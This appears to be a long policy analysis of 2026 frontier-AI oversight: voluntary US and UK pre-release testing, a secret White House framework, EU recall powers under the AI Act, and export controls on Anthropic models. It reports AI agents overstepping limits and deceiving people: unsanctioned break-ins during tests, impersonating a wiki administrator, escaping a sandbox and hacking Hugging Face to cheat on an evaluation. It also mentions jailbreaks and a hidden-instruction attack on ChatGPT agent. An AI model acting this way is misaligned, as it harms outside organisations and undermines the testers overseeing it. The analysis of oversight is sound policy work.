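Testers can also turn misuse into a task they can score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers and that AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding. A tester can set up a copy of a company's network and see whether the model gets in. Biology is harder to test because a model can give sophisticated laboratory advice but cannot supply the materials or do the physical experiments. This may help explain why the June order has a benchmark for cyber ability and none for biology. In both fields, testers can at least compare a person who has the model with a person who has only a search engine.

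Finally, misuse fell within the work of existing agencies. The June order assigns work to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which were already protecting government or financial systems. CAISI works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, which already deal with weapons. No department was obviously responsible for checking that commercial software obeys its owner. When CAISI arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, Cybersecurity Dive described the purpose as finding cybersecurity risks.

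### What the 2026 incidents changed

These reasons were more persuasive when loss of control was mostly a prediction. In August 2026, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during cyber tests that involved real outside systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The models attacked "real people and organizations" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Some agents tried to deceive people using invented human identities.

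In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They edited under a name that looked the same as an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. But Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it personifies software and obscures other important issues.

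AISI's tests were permissive, so the 19 actions are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But the findings do not depend on whether the agents had anything like a motive. If an agent enters a computer system outside the limits of its task, investigators can identify the system, the victim and the commands the agent ran. Testers can count such actions much as they count successful cyberattacks, so they can measure part of loss of control, although a low count would not prove that a model is aligned.

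Misuse and loss of control can also make each other worse. CSIS cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an early example of strong capabilities and loss of control multiplying the risk. Even the June order's narrow test is relevant to loss of control, because a cyber benchmark shows how much damage an agent could do if it escaped supervision, though not how likely it is to escape.

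SB 53's reporting rules would probably have missed the wiki case. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. Both laws use the same four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that nobody could control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents on the wiki impersonated somebody else's administrator. Moody writes that OpenAI apparently knew about the episode for months without disclosing it. The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed would probably fall outside the categories too, because the company found no attempt at concealment.

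The EU code goes further by requiring a signatory to reassess its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company. A break-in by one developer's AI agents could therefore oblige its competitors to reassess their own frameworks, although each company would judge for itself whether the event was serious enough.

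*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats unauthorised access by models as a documented risk that is no longer hypothetical. In November 2026 it still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. Anthropic did extend one of its tests, an automated audit, after its own incidents.

The federal response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the White House and six AI companies signed on September 29, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NIST's description of the renamed CAISI still gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples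 of demonstrable risks and does not mention loss of control.

The definitions in the two state laws are unlikely to change soon. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review every year how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers. The required review does not include the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. New York's new oversight office may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, the first due in 2028.

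## Government testing agreements that give access but no veto

In the United States and Britain, government staff can test a frontier model before the public sees it, but only because the developer lets them. If they object to what they find, the developer can still release the model.

### One agreement from start to finish

CAISI, the US testing centre, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines how the agreements work.

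A test begins when the developer hands over a model, often before release, though CAISI also tests models already on sale. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some evaluations covered advanced models that the public still could not use.

Developers "frequently" supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which implies that some developers don't, or don't for every model. If the public version refuses to write malware, testers learn only that the safeguards worked on that request. Without the safeguards, testers can see what the model would do for somebody who got past them or stole the weights. They also need the ordinary version, to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

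The tests can take place in classified settings, which helps when the right answer to a weapons question is secret. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. NIST's announcement mentions no right to publish the findings, no score that counts as failing, and no procedure for CAISI to follow if it thinks a model should stay off the market. NIST expects the findings to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

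Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model on June 1 and plans to release it on July 1. On June 20 the testers conclude that, with its safeguards off, the model could guide a small criminal gang into a hospital's network. They can warn the developer and the rest of the government, but they cannot block the release. The developer might postpone it, repair the filters, or decide that the filters are already good enough and go ahead. Going ahead may be the right decision, since the developer knows its filters better than the testers do. But unless it postpones, the model comes out on July 1 as planned, and the public may never learn of the warning.

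Britain's AISI also relies on developers' consent and has typically tested models before release. It has published some uncomfortable findings, such as the 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents. Publishing is the strongest response available to a tester that cannot block a release, because it lets customers, journalists and legislators put pressure on the company.

### Faults that OpenAI fixed

OpenAI described the results of both governments' tests in a September 2025 post. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the agent could take over the computer the agent was using for that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

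AISI worked on the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes or further training of the filters. OpenAI had given AISI versions of its models with some protections removed and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that checks for misuse, neither of which an outside attacker would have had.

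These cases are good evidence that government testers find real faults when a developer gives them unusual access, but weaker evidence about what happens when testers and developers disagree. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers, and the fix took a day. The arrangement would face a much harder test if testers found a fault that could be fixed only by delaying a launch for six months.

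### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a second way for the government to get access to frontier models, with the NSA in the central role. The White House had shelved and rewritten an earlier version of the order. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

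The framework has three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. And it can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to those partners, which may be well before its public release. If public release follows two months later, the government could first see the model about three months before the public does.

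A high score brings scrutiny, but the order places no restriction on designated models, so a developer may release one on the thirty-first day whatever the NSA found. Section 3(c) also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models.

The government gives up less in that clause than it appears to. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without one. The clause also restricts only section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and in the same month the administration used one of them, export control, against Anthropic.

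*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Congress could later attach a legal consequence to a score that the NSA already knows how to measure. But the benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous for another reason would still pass.

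The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. Keeping the benchmark secret has a purpose, since a published cyber test might show attackers which tasks the best models can now do. Officials may still share their assessments with developers.

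### The framework that the White House kept secret

Officials finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, reports that the White House agreed to a joint request to let developers continue A/B testing without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Depending on how the framework defines a release, some users might therefore try an early version of a covered model before the government has examined it.

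The framework reportedly applies only to proprietary models. If so, it leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can reverse their release.

On August 4, officials went through the finished framework for testing AI models with companies they had invited, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

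The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued by then. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the framework. It had requested them in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records.

The government answered on October 30 by withholding all 30 records, which total 60 pages. It had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security, from nine days before Trump signed the final version. The government identified this draft as the record that covers the framework's legal authority.

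The remaining 28 are emails to AI companies and one letter, naming the trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government's justification for secrecy has also changed. In August, a White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document merely because it was unclassified. By October, the government was arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that argument. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the framework describes what happens when the government objects to a release.

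### Requests that are hard to refuse

Before the framework was in place, officials had already asked a company to hold back a model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the administration had asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied but said that government control over early access should not become "the long-term default" (quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE, 2026).

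No published rule required OpenAI to agree to the White House's request. But the administration had just issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI could reasonably expect an order if it refused.

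Reports conflict on what happened next. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early customers. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* cites an official who insisted that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

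The list of withheld records supports the CNBC version, at least for early customers. The 28 messages run from June 25, the day the GPT-5.6 request became public, to September 17. The government said it identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Officials were therefore clearing customers for pre-release use, and began before the framework existed. The messages don't show that anyone in government approved a general release.

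*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but a licensing system would have published criteria, an official who signs the decision and a way to appeal. No public evidence links this pressure to a test result. Axios's source cited security concerns about GPT-5.6, but not a finding by CAISI or the NSA that the model had failed a test.

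### The models that AISI did not get

AISI depends on developers' consent to test their models, and in September 2026 it found that it also depends on the US government's. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI.

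A senior US official told Politico that the White House asked for the models to be held from British testers because "they're American companies", and described the practice as American policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This second reason makes sense for a version without safeguards, which could reveal how to attack software that American agencies had not yet fixed, but less sense for the ordinary versions, which anyone could buy by the time Politico published its story.

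The request also fits the sequence in section 3, under which the government sees a covered model before the trusted partners do. If the framework treats AISI as a partner, British testers would always get access after American ones. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Politico reported that the companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper article about the end of the dispute. Anthropic also limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

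On October 11, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed its decision and that British officials could test advanced American models again. The interruption had been publicly known for 17 days.

AISI could do little to shorten the delay. Britain has no statute that requires a developer to hand over a model, so AISI could not challenge a refusal in court or threaten a penalty. British ministers could only ask. They succeeded this time, which suggests that Washington values the relationship, but the reported reversal would not prevent another request like the first.

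The episode also shows that a developer's goodwill may not be enough to preserve access. Anthropic and OpenAI had let AISI test their models for years and had received useful findings in return, but that access could stop without either company changing its mind about testing.

### Whether voluntary access is worth having

The best argument for these agreements is that they already exist. By May 2026, CAISI had tested dozens of models, while Congress had passed no law requiring developers to submit them. State laws demand less than the agreements provide. California's SB 53 requires risk summaries, which do not give anyone access to the model with its safeguards removed. A tester who has that version for three weeks can learn things a summary would leave out, including things the developer does not know.

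Cooperation can also make the tests better. A company that wants to know its weaknesses will explain how its filters work and answer questions quickly. If the law required testing, the same company might have its lawyers work out the minimum it must supply, especially if the results could keep its product off the market. The one-day fix to ChatGPT agent came from a cooperative relationship.

The developer controls much of what government testers can conclude, because it decides when to hand over the model and how much time remains before the launch. A test that needs six weeks cannot finish in a four-week window, and the testers may then honestly report that they found nothing. As with the developers' own tests, that is weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker still if the developer withheld the version without safeguards.

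A tester that wants access to the next model has a reason to keep its objections private. There is no public evidence that CAISI or AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and AISI's report on the 19 unsanctioned actions is evidence that AISI has not. CAISI is harder to judge from outside because so much of its work on American models stays within government.

The lack of a published standard for failing does more damage. When a developer admits that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, CAISI can try to find out whether the model has it. But even a clear finding that it does would not count as a failure, because CAISI has announced no level at which a model should stay off the market, and the NSA's secret threshold only determines which models the government examines. Officials can always say afterwards that the risk was acceptable, and nobody can show that they have broken their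 own rule.

A government could publish such a level even without the power to enforce it. A developer that released a model above that level would then have to do so openly and defend the decision to its customers and insurers. Choosing the level is difficult. For cyberattacks it might be a score on a set of simulated networks, but no one has a usable score for alignment.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes more modest changes. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the government's evaluation standards. They have the secure facilities to do so, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation considers the added time and expense of another assessor manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.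 Cleared agencies would still make the final decision on which models are covered, and a developer could still sell a covered model.

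## The EU AI Office's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had a legal power that American and British testers lack. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. In EU product law, withdrawing a product stops further supply, and recalling it also takes it back from customers. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own servers would mean switching it off for users in the EU.

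As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced any use of this power. Article 93 of the AI Act, which grants it, does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so it could have made one privately. Officials have publicly mentioned recalls only as something they could do.

### From a suspicion to a recall

The process can start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission to advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. A majority of the panel's members must agree, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU law.

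After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers to investigate, but it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission has no deadline and may decide to do nothing. The developer has no right of reply at this stage. The Commission can also take the later steps without an alert.

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, or for anything else it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. Each request must state its purpose, its legal basis, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission decides how long the deadline is. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, lets a developer ask for more time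 if it gives its reasons before the deadline.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the Board. It may do so if the answers it received under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not it has asked for information first. The Commission can demand access to the model. Under the procedural regulation, this can include the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers try.

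CAISI and AISI get this kind of access only if a developer agrees. In Europe, a developer can be fined for refusing. It can object to the outside experts the Commission appoints, for example because one recently worked for a competitor, but it has no general right to decline an evaluation.

*Article 93* lists three measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and a foreign developer's representative in the EU;
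- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Article 93 sets no deadline. The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure, and the developer can use that dialogue to offer commitments, such as stronger filters. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare the matter closed. If the Commission had opened proceedings to fine the developer, it can reopen them if the developer breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

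Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product safety checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to appeal, and give it at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

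If the Commission gave a developer two weeks to supply information, spent four weeks on an evaluation and then allowed the minimum 10 working days for a response, eight weeks would pass before it could request a withdrawal, not counting the time officials need to read the answers and write the decision. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three months after Mythos 5.1, so the Commission could easily finish its case against a model just as a newer one replaced it.

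### What refusal would cost

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, breaches the Act in other ways, fails to properly answer a request for information, or refuses access for an evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. It can also challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period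 pauses while a case is before the Court.

In the invented release described earlier, releasing the model now instead of a year later was worth $2 billion to its developer. Suppose a quarter of that, $500 million, comes from European customers, and the developer's worldwide turnover is $40 billion. Obeying a request to keep the model out of Europe for the year would cost $500 million, while defying it could cost up to 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. The developer would save money by defying the Commission if it expected a fine of less than about 42% of the maximum. Fines must be proportionate, so it could not assume that it would face the maximum.

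This example leaves out harm to the company's reputation and possible further fines. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow as long as the company refused, but sets no amount for them.

### Whether an admission is enough

Suppose a developer makes the weapon admission from the earlier example and then releases the model in Europe. That admission is enough to start the process because it gives the scientific panel a reason to suspect a specific risk. The AI Office can ask questions or open an evaluation without proving anything first. The difficulty comes at Article 93, which covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

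Only the second measure, reducing a risk, requires a "serious and substantiated concern". That concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92, carried out by the AI Office or experts it appoints. The developer's own tests do not count, so its admission that it cannot verify a model does not by itself meet the condition.

On a strict reading, the Commission needs at least as much evidence to recall a model as to request better filters. A recall is much harsher, and it would be odd if officials had to complete an evaluation before requesting filters but could order a recall without one. The explanatory text for these articles, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives this reading some support. It mentions risk mitigation "in the case of identified systemic risks", and a developer has not identified a risk merely by being unable to rule it out.

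On a looser reading, the Commission needs no evaluation. The lawmakers attached that condition to the second measure but not the third, and a court may assume they did so on purpose. The explanatory text also lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately, after the phrase about identified risks. The Commission could then treat a developer's admission as one piece of evidence among several. If a developer admitted a possible weapons risk and somebody then published a universal jailbreak for the model, officials could reasonably think it necessary to restrict the model while they tested it.

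The looser reading fits the wording better, but the strict one is safer for officials who expect to defend their decision in court, because a judge would ask why a lighter measure was not enough. A developer's admission that it lacks proof of safety does little to answer that question, because it doesn't show whether the model's filters work. No court has yet had to choose between the readings.

Under either reading, the Commission does not have to prove a breach of the Act before it requests a recall, although a breach would strengthen its case. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. A developer that admitted a danger and had no explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable might be breaching that duty. The breach would be the lack of an explanation, and the admission would only draw attention to it.

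Proving a breach can also be much easier than proving danger. The AI Office could show that a company reported an incident late by comparing two dates, without assessing what the model can do. But late reporting would normally justify a fine, and would justify a recall only if the delay had hidden a serious risk.

An admission that nobody can verify a model's alignment would be harder to use. If an evaluation showed the model deceiving its supervisors in a particular setting, officials would have something concrete to act on. If it showed nothing, officials, like the developer, would be unable to show whether the model was aligned, and they would have no substantiated concern to put in a decision.

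### Models that are not yet on the market

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models already on sale. But the Act does not require approval before release, so a developer may launch a model while an evaluation is still running.

Article 93 is less clear about whether the AI Office can stop a launch. Restricting a model's availability could include blocking its release, but withdrawing or recalling a model assumes it has already been released. The Act also imposes its duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop a model and place it on the market. OpenAI is the provider of the models it sells, but its lawyers could argue that it is not yet the provider of a model it has only tested.

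The procedural regulation, which took effect on August 10, 2026, gives the Commission its clearest authority to stop a launch. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", without a completed evaluation. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one.

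An admission alone would not meet this test, since admitting a danger does not breach the Act, but it might if the developer had also failed to assess the risk. If a developer announced that it would launch a model it thought might help make weapons, and had never assessed that risk, the Commission could try to prevent the launch.

A developer would have good grounds to challenge such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act on arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither provision mentions keeping a model off the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers had not granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already includes the power to restrict a model, and that the regulation only makes it available sooner.

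The Commission may order interim measures "before opening proceedings" that could lead to a fine. Read literally, this wording would end the Commission's emergency power over a company's conduct once it opened a formal case about it, and the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office's powers took effect less than two weeks after the first documented case of AI agents escaping a test environment and attacking another company's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models exploited an unknown flaw in outside software to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. On July 31, senior Commission officials responded to this incident and similar ones at Anthropic by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems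 for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August. The Office has since opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

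The August requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Some covered safety and security, others copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the recipients as the main developers, but Cornelißen cites an Agence Europe report that most did not yet have informal contact with the Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. The requests are therefore better evidence that the Office was gathering general information about the industry than that it was pursuing the companies behind the summer's incidents.

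In September the Commission also faced questions about when it had learned of another incident. OpenAI publicly confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used the German-language wiki, which is based in Graz, Austria. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" but declined to say when this one had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty.

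On September 11 Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control. On September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

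Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported on October 9 that the AI Office was seeking information directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was urging developers to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. No EU rule makes passing such tests a condition of release.

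Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin the following week. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated them as the first test of the rules. The requests concern the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent them because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

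Documents that a company volunteers do not count as answers under Article 91. The formal requests that the Office sent in October therefore allow it to demand access to the models under Article 92 if it finds the answers inadequate.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question concerns both what developers can verify about their models and what the models have already done.

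Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers. Formal investigations could open as early as that month, according to Bloomberg. The Commission was thus considering whether to open its first formal case four months after gaining its powers. These cases would concern possible fines for past conduct, and opening an investigation would not require either company to take a model off the market.

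### What holds the Commission back

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One reason for doubt is that the agents broke out during the companies' own tests, while the Act regulates models that developers place on the market. If the Commission acted and a court agreed with the doubters, the Act might not cover the loss-of-control incidents that regulators have found easiest to document.

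Even where the Act clearly applies, the Commission has to substantiate its concern. Its testers face the same limits as the developers' testers, and deeper access helps only if there are enough people to use it. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan, while the August requests went to more than 30 companies.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of its scientific panel, and ENISA's tests add capacity. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, the European think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. They also call on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

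Court review gives officials another reason to move slowly. A developer could ask the EU courts to annul a request to withdraw a model, and the first such case would probably decide between the two readings of Article 93. The request would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it. If the Commission lost, every later request would be harder to make, so officials have a reason to start with a strong case. They may wait for a clear incident even if they could lawfully act on a developer's admission that it cannot verify its model.

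The US government's reaction is a further consideration because OpenAI and Anthropic are American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A recall of a leading American model would be a much more visible target for such threats than a request for documents. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels had failed to win Trump over to a global AI agreement and hoped for better prospects after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. This does not prove that trade pressure has delayed a decision. The Commission has kept questioning both companies, and four months is not long for a first case under a new law.

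A developer can also avoid the Act's duties on a model by not offering it in Europe. Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. This makes harsh measures riskier for the Commission, because European businesses could lose access to the best models if developers responded by launching elsewhere first. When journalists asked in September which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer.

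Barring a model from the EU market would also give Europeans limited protection. The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over was in Austria, and agents running on servers in the United States could have reached it whether or not OpenAI sold anything in the EU. The Commission can decide whether a developer may offer a model to European customers, but it has much less control over what the model does from servers outside the EU.

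## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US Commerce Department moved much faster in June 2026 than the European Commission has since August, and did so without a statute written for AI models. On June 12 it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to restrict two Anthropic models released three days earlier. Anthropic took both offline that night. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the restrictions as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model. They lasted 18 days.

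### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Like their successors in September, the two were versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which about 200 organisations use Mythos models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described it as "made safe for general use". Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened for dangerous requests and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

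Anthropic acknowledged at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, according to the trade site VKTR. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the test results in the system card. Outsiders competing for rewards made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. An automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

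AISI got further. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it could make the model take several malicious steps in a row as an agent, though the model never completed a long attack. AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a short testing period.

The US government therefore had both a public admission and a supporting British finding from the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the company had also notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object.

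### From a phone call to a shutdown

A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, changed officials' minds. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

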